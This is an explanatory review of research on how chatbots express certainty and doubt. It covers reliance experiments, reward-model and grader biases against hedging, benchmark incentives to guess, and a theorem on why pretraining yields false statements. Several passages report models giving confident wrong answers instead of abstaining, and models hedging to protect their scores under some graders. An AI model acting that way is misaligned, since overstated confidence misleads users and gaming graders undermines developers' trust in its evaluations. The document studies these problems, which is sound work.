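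The third experiment compared subjects, using questions from the same set of exam questions as the 2023 audit but without their options. The table shows how often people relied on each kind of phrase:

| | Mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate phrases | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
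| Weakeners | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

People relied more on answers about mathematics, possibly because they think computers are good at calculating. Zhou and colleagues find this ironic, since a chat model of this kind continues a text instead of calculating.

The table supports the paper's point that calibrated words are not enough, but it also shows that the setting has a much smaller effect than the wording. Changing the subject shifts reliance by about 10 points at most, while changing a weakener to a strengthener shifts it by at least 75. Going by the bilingual study described earlier, the language of the conversation matters about as much as the subject. A team with limited time should probably get the markers right before working on greetings.

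### "I'm not sure" in medical answers

In the games, participants had little more than the start of a sentence to judge by. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants had help from a fictional search engine that wrote out its answers and linked to sources, and they could also use any other source. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

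Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI search engine's answers without hedges. The other two groups saw hedges in half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other's were impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Half of the search engine's answers were wrong.

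People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the model's answers, agreed with them less often, and gave more correct answers themselves than people who saw no hedges. An analysis not planned in advance suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

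The gain in accuracy is surprising at first, because the researchers attached the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so nobody could use them to tell which answers were wrong. The most likely explanation is that hedges made people check the answers, and that checking usually worked better than trusting a search engine that was wrong half the time.

An invented example shows when this works. Suppose that a search engine gets four of eight questions right, and that people accept every unhedged answer and check every hedged one. Their checks give the right answer three times out of four. Without hedges, they get four questions right. With hedges on four answers chosen at random, they get an average of five right, two from the unhedged answers and three from the hedged ones. But if the search engine were right 90% of the time, the same random hedges would lower their average score from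 7.2 to 6.6, because their checks would be less accurate than the search engine. The result therefore supports hedging when a system is unreliable, but an accurate system has to hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong.

The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is also weaker than it seems. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be chance. In the Marvin game, the reliance rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 8% for "It is not clear, maybe it's", a difference of one person. However, both rates were so low that there was little room for a difference.

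Kim and colleagues, however, describe marketing experiments in which Oba and Berger found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". One way to reconcile the findings is that the first person strengthens whatever the phrase conveys, whether a mild recommendation ("I feel like") or a warning ("I'm not sure").

Based on this experiment, Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users. Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, considered the risk that admitting doubt may make a system seem more honest and lead people to trust it more than they should.

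### Longer explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and an explanation can persuade people even if it contains no words that express certainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this with 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered short-answer trivia questions. Participants read each question with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right.

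The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter of its answer. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Both methods differ from the resampling the faithfulness studies used.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were much further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' own confidence was. The researchers call this difference the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, it arose mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to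 78% of the time. For people's estimates, the figure was about 59% to 60%, not much better than guessing.

The choice of questions may make people look somewhat more credulous than they are. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the multiple-choice set and PaLM 2 on 50%. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as they are on an ordinary mix of questions would have overestimated both, even if no particular explanation misled them. The choice of questions doesn't affect the comparison between right and wrong answers. The models' confidence distinguished the two fairly well, but the explanations didn't convey that information.

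In a second round of experiments, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, each at three lengths. The shortest versions contained only the answer and a phrase expressing that level of certainty, about 9 words in all. The median length was 24 to 34 words for the middle versions and 64 to 115 for the longest, depending on the model.

As in the games, people were more confident when the model sounded more confident. At any given level of stated certainty, they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra words didn't help them judge the answers. When a right and a wrong answer were paired at random, people had given the right one the higher estimate 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and the marker. That difference is small enough that it could be due to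 chance.

Some of the explanations were a poor guide because readers have little reason to treat a model's arguments as evidence when it can argue plausibly for either certainty or doubt. For example, when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure of a correct answer about colliding carts, it said the carts might be moving in different directions. This was impossible because the carts had stuck together.

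Other kinds of evidence can also make people too sure. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with model explanations, retrieved passages or both. They were rarely confident unaided, but with help their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Retrieved passages made them more confident than explanations alone did, whether they were right or wrong.

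The style of an explanation may matter less than its length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the kind of explanation people received substantially changed how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The task made a clearer difference, as people's confidence matched their accuracy better on one of the two data sets than on the other.

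### Recognizing a doubtful answer and doing better

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model's wording followed its confidence. They reused the responses they had already collected, keeping only those in which the wording participants saw happened to match the model's confidence in that answer. In these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

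But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before. They answered after reading the model's answer, and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They lacked the knowledge to improve on an answer even if they recognized it was doubtful.

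In the medical experiment, randomly placed hedges improved people's answers, while in this experiment better-placed hedges did not. The most obvious difference is that participants in the medical experiment could consult other sources. A hedge seems to improve decisions mainly when the reader has a better source to consult. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure" can check a reference book, but someone with no time and no other source may take the model's best guess anyway.

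Even so, a hedge can be useful to a person who can't find a better answer, because many decisions don't require one. Someone who learns that a model is unsure about a dose can put off taking the medicine, and someone who learns that it is unsure about an investment can keep the money in the bank. Participants answering multiple-choice questions can't hold off in this way, because they have to pick an answer however doubtful they are.

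### Real conversations

To study what people do outside the laboratory, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. The answers came from two collections of English conversations that run up to 2025. One contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people shared publicly. The other contains ChatGPT conversations collected with the users' consent.

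A language model sorted 368,644 user replies to claims or recommendations that could be verified into three kinds: checking, where the user asked for a source or for confirmation ("Are you sure?"); challenging, where the user disputed the answer or offered a correction; and accepting, where the user carried on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin found that people responded only slightly differently when an answer expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for factors such as topic, length and model, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for these answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. The two ratios were 23% and 24% higher when an answer suggested verifying the information, and 83% and 109% higher when it was a partial refusal.

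The same calculation for the Marvin game shows that participants looked up about 0.16 plain statements for every one they relied on, and about 9.5 answers with weakeners for every one they relied on. The ratio for weakeners was about 60 times the ratio for plain statements, compared with 1.1 times in real conversations.

Part of this contrast comes from what the two studies could observe. If someone reads "I'm not sure" and opens a search engine, the conversation doesn't show it. Biswas and Lin count this person as accepting the answer if the conversation continues, and exclude the answer if it doesn't. Yet this person behaved like the participants who chose to look up Marvin's answer. Biswas and Lin also can't show what the hedges caused, since chatbots may hedge more on questions that users would have checked anyway, or on questions where there is nothing to check.

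The hedges also differed. Marvin put "I'm not sure, maybe it's" directly before a single fact. Biswas and Lin searched whole answers for phrases that express uncertainty, and a long answer can easily contain a "might" unrelated to the claim the user cares about. 62% of Grok's answers contained at least one such phrase, and readers who see hedges that often may stop noticing them.

Answers can also sound reliable without expressing certainty. Nearly 32% of the answers that users could have checked appealed to research, experts or some other authority, though Biswas and Lin's check of their software suggests that about 21% is more accurate. Only 1.3% gave a web address. Users more often checked and challenged answers that included either an appeal to authority or a web address, so there is no sign that appeals to authority discourage questions.

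Users scrutinise answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. Scrutiny was most common in conversations about technical problems and least common in those about writing. The features of an answer, including its hedges, predicted the user's next reply only slightly better than chance. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it somewhat better.

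These records don't refute the experiments, but they suggest that in everyday use people may mostly accept answers by default and check them when they have their own reasons to. If so, confident wording would cause fewer mistakes than the games imply, since people would have accepted many of the same answers in any tone, and doubtful wording would prevent fewer. To change what people do, a hedge would probably have to be rare enough to stand out and close enough to the doubtful claim that the reader can tell what to check.

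## Why training discourages models from expressing doubt

A hedge near a doubtful claim can prompt people to check the claim, but chatbots seldom provide one. According to the safety argument, this is because training pushes models to sound certain. One can test this by examining how each part of a model's development affects hedging: the text the model learns from, the people who compare its answers, the reward model fitted to their choices, and the tests developers use to rank the finished product.

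### Hedges in the training text

An encyclopedia gives a minor politician's date of birth without hedging because the writer looked it up. Pretraining on thousands of such entries teaches a model to state dates of birth plainly, even when it doesn't know them.

The model's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, since they are spread over many dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to keep these probabilities roughly calibrated, because if raising or lowering the probabilities of all the more likely texts together would improve the model's predictions, further training would make that change. But the software picks a single date, and the sentence around it reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 99% or 1%.

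The hedges in the training text do little to teach a model to express its own doubt, because they express the writer's. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto similarly suggest that models merely imitate how people use such phrases. Models may also sound too sure because they imitate text that does, rather than because of human feedback.

We can compare the explanations by looking at base models, which have only been pretrained. If imitation were the only cause, base models should already use more strengtheners than weakeners.

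### The same models at different stages

Zhou and colleagues gave the prompts from their 2023 audit to three models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a model with supervised fine-tuning on example answers to instructions, and a model trained with RLHF. The base and fine-tuned models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF model used more expressions of certainty. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between the base versions and the chat versions, which had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF.

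Only the GPT-3 comparison separates the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning, and it includes one model per stage. OpenAI may also have changed other things between releases. Two small chatbots in the audit still used more weakeners, so the reversal isn't universal.

The comparison is good evidence that the surplus of strengtheners does not come from pretraining text. However, it concerns the balance between strengtheners and weakeners, and most wrong answers in ordinary use contain neither. Pretraining is still a plausible source of these plain wrong answers, and people rely on plain statements almost as much as on answers with strengtheners.

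### What the raters chose

To find out why RLHF might have this effect, Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for markers. Each dataset contains pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Texts containing | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Chosen, out of 100 such texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47 |
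| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48 |

Strengtheners too were slightly rarer in the texts that raters chose, so the raters did not favour certainty. When the two texts in a pair differed in their markers of certainty or doubt, raters chose weakened texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. But raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones, so it would be about as accurate to say that they preferred answers with no marker.

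The pattern in the table may reflect raters' preference for correct answers rather than a dislike of hedges. In the 2023 audit, 32% of answers with a weakener were right, compared with about 47% of the others. A rater could ignore tone, pick the right answer when only one of the two is right, and otherwise choose at random. Given one answer of each kind, this rater would choose the hedged one about 42% of the time, which is a stronger preference for unhedged answers than the datasets show. The figures don't transfer directly, because the datasets include summaries and conversations as well as factual questions.

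### How a small preference can grow

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Zhou and colleagues also examined a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about the capitals of various countries, each followed by only the start of a reply, such as "I think it's", and recorded its scores. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

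Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.9 points means people would prefer the plain statement to the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference was far weaker. If they chose the plain statement in about 54 or 55 of every 100 such pairs, a lead of 0.2 points would account for it.

The reward model probably did not exaggerate the raters' preference by that much. Real pairs differ in many ways besides the marker, which dilutes its effect. The test replies also contained no answer, which makes them unlike the texts the reward model learned from. The ranking of the scores is more reliable than their size, but even the ranking differs from people's behavior in the Marvin game, where they relied on strengtheners slightly more than on plain statements.

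The next step of RLHF can magnify even a small gap in scores. Developers usually train the language model to raise its score while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty and a hedged wording scores $\Delta$ points lower than a plain one, the ideal solution is

$$\frac{P(\text{hedged})}{P(\text{plain})} = \frac{P_0(\text{hedged})}{P_0(\text{plain})} \cdot e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

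where $P_0$ is the probability before RLHF. With a gap of 0.2 points and a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of hedging shrink to about a seventh. A model that used to hedge half of its answers would then hedge 12% of them. Actual training stops short of the ideal solution, so this isn't an estimate for any real model, but it shows that the gaps in the preference data are not too small to matter.

### Do newer reward models still score hedges lower?

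In preference data, hedged answers may also be worse answers, which makes the effect of hedging hard to isolate. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 added and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse of two different answers had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before the scores were added.

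Leng and colleagues also compared the confidence that language models stated on a set of common-sense questions before and after preference training. It was fairly spread out before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. In their own RLHF runs, accuracy generally improved while calibration got worse. Calibration improved when they used a reward model retrained to favour high confidence only on good answers, which suggests that the reward model was a cause of the overconfidence.

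All of this concerns confidence stated as a number. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested wording directly. They studied five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading ranking and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. A reward model that can tell right from wrong should produce this order:

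$$r(\text{right, plain}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

All five reward models usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, which is the reverse of the correct order. Their accuracy in picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged.

Reward models seem to penalize the hedging phrase itself. Fein and colleagues found a single direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score plain answers above hedged ones on questions they could judge correctly, and did the reverse on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%, so penalizing hedges had not been helping them recognize good answers.

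Developers can change a reward model's biases. The OpenAssistant model strongly favoured long answers, whereas several of the newer models penalize length, apparently because their developers overcorrected for the older bias when filtering the training data. All five models still penalize hedging, perhaps because fewer developers have tried to remove that bias.

Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with these reward models, so their results don't show how much the penalty affects a chatbot's wording. The largest companies don't publish their reward models, which may behave differently. Some useful hedging survives training, at least in the open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested, which hedged more often when they were wrong.

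### When another model does the grading

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers, because people are slower and more expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect the grades. The researchers took answers that people had already marked right or wrong and added common strengtheners or weakeners from Zhou and colleagues' list. They then gave each edited answer to five model judges, along with the correct answer.

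Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they expressed neither certainty nor doubt, 90% when they expressed certainty and only 48% when they expressed doubt. For the larger Llama 3 70B, doubt in the answer lowered the acceptance rate only from 95% to 92%. Human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct, so here the models did not simply copy a human bias.

Some of the low grades may be defensible. The weakeners included phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict judge might treat the answer that follows as a refusal. Larger judges were less sensitive to hedges, so stronger models released since GPT-4o, the newest judge tested, may penalize them less.

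Graders can also make the opposite mistake and reward too much hedging. If a judge only looks for false claims, a model can avoid them by being vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a penalty to prevent this. The number of hedges allowed depends on the description's length, and each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%.

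Developers may train models to express less doubt on purpose, because some models hedge to protect their scores. The penalty is meant to catch only systematic hedging, but it counts hedging phrases without checking whether the model had reason to be unsure. A model looking at a blurred photograph, for example, may have good reason to hedge more than the formula allows.

### Why guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, then

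$$\text{expected score of a guess} = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p, \qquad \text{score of abstaining} = 0$$

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$, the chance that the guess is right, is above zero. OpenAI uses the example of an unknown birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would average about three points and 997 false answers, while one that always abstains would get no points and make no false claims.

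Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version. If the number of possible answers is finite and at least one of them would earn the point, some answer must have a chance above zero of being right. So abstaining is never the best policy under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is.

The result depends on wrong answers carrying no penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The same threshold applies to relying on an answer when a right one gains 1 and a wrong one loses $\lambda$.

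With $\lambda = 0$ the threshold disappears. This setting gives the usual reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where developers train a model on problems whose answers software can check. Right-or-wrong grading therefore shapes some models directly during training, and it also influences which models developers release.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test, once unchanged and once with an instruction to make a best guess if unsure.

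| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini would score higher with a small penalty for wrong answers, anything above about 0.08 points each.

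GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the test questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. Someone using the model to find information would have been better off without those answers.

Developers who try to reduce errors face the same trade-off with larger models. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also fell for the other three, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank the more cautious version of each model below the original.

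Most prominent tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gives any, and not much. On its ten-point scale, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing a hallucination earns 5 or 6.

Developers don't have to follow this incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained far more often than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model could use it to decide whether to guess or abstain.

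The derivation explains why models rarely abstain, but not why they rarely hedge. If the grader ignores the hedge, "It's probably Nouakchott" earns the same point as "It's Nouakchott", so training would favor neither wording. But if the grader rejects a fraction $q$ of right answers because they contain a hedge, a hedged guess earns $p(1-q)$. This is less than $p$ for any $q$ above zero, so even a slight bias in the grader makes the plain wording the better choice. With a judge like Llama 3 8B, a hedge would cut the expected score roughly in half.

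### How doubt works inside one model

Training might affect how a model hedges without affecting how often it abstains or what confidence scores it gives. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (August 2026) looks for a mechanism shared by these three behaviors in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

The researchers used 450 short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the reader learns that it isn't in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say it might be. If the reader also learns that it isn't in the red box, the model should say it is in the blue one. Depending on the test, the model could express doubt with a word such as "might", with "I don't know", or with a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

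The model was always certain when the story settled the question. When the story left it open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a score. The 80% may be too high because the prompt asked for confidence in "the answer" without having the model state one, so the model could have been fully confident that the story leaves the question open.

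To see what produced these responses, the researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, each of which tends to become active in particular situations. About 20 features were mostly responsible for the model saying "might". When the researchers suppressed them, the share of correct expressions of doubt fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty had no effect, and the model still said "is". The model seems to express certainty by default, and doubt only when a small group of features overrides that default.

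The researchers then amplified the same features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain:

| Way of expressing doubt | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected by amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A score below 5 | 241 | 1 |

Hedging and abstaining therefore share part of a mechanism. It is less clear whether numeric scores use it too. Before the change, the model already gave the score 5 an average probability of 95% in these cases, so the features may have pushed in the right direction but too weakly to change the result. Either way, a developer who fixes a model's wording can't assume that its numbers will improve too. Leng and colleagues' findings on numeric scores also may not hold for hedges, which makes the direct tests of wording by Fein and colleagues more valuable.

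A model might default to certainty because training penalized hedges, or because it learned mostly from statements without hedges. The researchers examined only the finished Qwen3-4B, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the experiment on the base version would show whether the default existed before anyone rated the model's answers.

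## Why gaps in knowledge remain as models improve

Training that discourages models from expressing doubt matters only while they lack some of the knowledge people ask them for, because a model that was always right could state everything plainly without misleading anyone. Zhou and colleagues expected such gaps to last as models improve, but did not test this. Later work mostly supports this expectation, though current models differ greatly in how often they say something false when they don't know the answer.

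### What causes the gaps

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025) separates errors caused by vague or misleading questions from errors caused by the model and its training data. Extra knowledge helps with faulty training data, but it doesn't clarify a vague question. The table divides the causes more finely and gives a rough judgment of what would help with each.

| Cause | Example question | Larger model | Web search | Longer reasoning |
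|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare in the training text | "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely |
| The fact is newer than the training text | "What is the price of gold this morning?" | No | Yes | No |
| The fact is private | "What did my doctor write about me on Monday?" | No | Only with access to the notes | No |
| The question is ambiguous | "How do I block calls on my phone?" | Rarely | No | Can reveal the ambiguity |
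| The question presupposes something false | "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" | Often | Usually | Often |
| Nobody knows the answer | "What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday?" | No | No | No |
| The answer takes calculation | "How many Ds are there in DEEPSEEK?" | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually |

When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. Larger models can store more facts of this kind. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on a test of expert knowledge in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, suggested that its size might be the reason. Elon Musk had just said that the model had 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reasoning rarely helps, because facts like a stranger's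 birthday can't be worked out by thinking.

A model also lacks information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's cutoff is March 2026 and that Google warns its knowledge of some fields may be even older. The model was therefore about six months out of date when Google announced it. Its successor will have a later cutoff but will also lack information about events after that date.

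Outdated text can do more harm than missing text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026) points out that training data contains errors and outdated information as well as knowledge. A model trained on hundreds of statements that someone holds an office they have since left will name that person every time, with high intrinsic confidence.

Ambiguity is a different problem, because a model could know everything about phones and still give useless advice if it assumes the user means a mobile when they mean a landline. The solution is to ask the user, but the models that Sadi and colleagues tested usually did not.

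A model's failure to correct a false presupposition may not come from a gap in its knowledge. Most models were presumably trained on text saying that Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, but a model that nearly always gives an answer might still supply a year if asked when he won his second.

Letter counting shows how reasoning can close a gap. Models process text in chunks, so a model might receive "DEEPSEEK" as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", without seeing the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solves this by spelling the word out and checking each letter in turn. But models can't do some other calculations however long they reason. OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives the example of decrypting a message. If the encryption is strong enough, even a superhuman AI would have to admit that it can't read it.

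Some of these gaps are permanent, so it is almost trivially true that gaps will remain. It is harder to determine how often models fill them with false answers.

### A lower bound on false statements

The theory is most developed for rare facts. In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a model to state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. In OpenAI's analogy, an algorithm can learn to label photos as cats or dogs because cats and dogs look different. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, no algorithm will do well on new photos, because nothing in a photo reveals a birthday.

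The proof shows, in four steps, that a model bad at recognizing true statements must also be bad at producing them.

1. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as "This person was born on that date", and divide them into a set $V$ of valid statements and a set $E$ of errors. A pretrained model gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to the statements in $E$.
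2. Set up a recognition test. Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text, which we assume contains only true statements. The other half are false statements picked at random.
3. Use the model to take the test. If it gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements, count this as the answer "valid". Otherwise count it as "error". Call the share of wrong answers $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$.
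4. Work out what each kind of mistake on the test implies about the statements the model produces.

The model produces each false statement it accepts with probability above $1/|E|$, while that statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Each such mistake therefore makes up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test.

The model can also reject true statements because it gives them low probabilities. If these statements make up 20% of the training text, a calibrated model will also give about 20% of its total probability to statements below the threshold. Nearly all of that 20% must go to false statements, because there are few true ones and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. On the test, rejecting the true statements adds only 10 percentage points to the model's error rate, because true statements make up half of the test. The probability of generating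 these false statements is therefore again about twice the corresponding test error.

Putting both together gives

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The first correction, $|V|/|E|$, is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The second, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

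An invented example shows how close the bound can be to a model's actual error rate. A model has to learn the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to come up. It learns 800 of them perfectly and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days for each of the other 200. On the recognition test, it wrongly rejects the 200 true statements it hasn't learned and classifies all the others correctly, which gives an error rate of 10%. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.3%, and $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the model must state a false birthday at least 19.7% of the time. It actually does so 19.9% of the time, slightly less than 20% because its guesses about the 200 people are occasionally right.

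### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many birthdays a model will fail to learn, which the bound doesn't show, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If one mention of a birthday were removed from the training text, a model could still learn that birthday from any other mention. If there were no other mention, the birthday would be new to the model. The share of mentions that are a birthday's only mention therefore estimates how often the next birthday to come up will be one the model has never seen.

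A model can only guess at facts that follow no pattern and that it has never seen, so its error rate on patternless facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20% is a share of mentions rather than of people. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 times, with 80 mentions divided among four celebrities and one mention each for 20 other people. Birthdays that appear once make up 20% of the mentions, but they belong to 20 of the 24 people in the text.

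The exact result is looser than the rule of thumb. If $s$ is the share that appears once, $N$ the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With $s$ at 20%, 364 wrong answers per question and a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed error rate depends on how much text there is:

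| Training examples | Error rate of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

The rule of thumb is therefore accurate only for models trained on a very large body of text, as modern models are. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can achieve an error rate of about $s$, so in their setting the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the bound.

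Country capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in the training text, so $s$ is about zero and the bound allows a model to get every capital right. Models do rarely make mistakes about capitals. However, they can still make errors when $s$ is low. For example, models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear in several places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

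Better models have eliminated some other errors. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model continues "She lost it and was completely out of" using only the words "out of", which don't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should come next. If it picks "her mind" with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ when the sentence starts with "She" and $q$ when it starts with "He", so its error rate averaged over the two sentences is one half for any $q$. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limitation.

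More training text won't necessarily stop a model from getting birthdays wrong. An archive of local obituaries would teach it about many new people, but most of their birthdays would appear only once, so $s$ could stay the same or rise. A larger model can still remember more of what it has read, and developers can add text that repeats useful facts. The theorem limits what a model can say correctly about facts missing from its training text, but developers can change how many facts are missing.

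### Why ignorance need not lead to false answers

The theorem applies to a pretrained model that answers from memory. Some of its assumptions favor the model, such as training text without errors. It also assumes that people ask about facts in proportion to how often the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but expect even higher error rates when the assumption does not hold.

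Calibration is the assumption that matters most. Suppose the model in the birthday example answers "I don't know" for the 200 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. It now makes no false statements. But the training text gives a date for each of these people, so the model no longer matches the text. Its $\delta$ rises from zero to 20%, and the lower bound on its error rate disappears.

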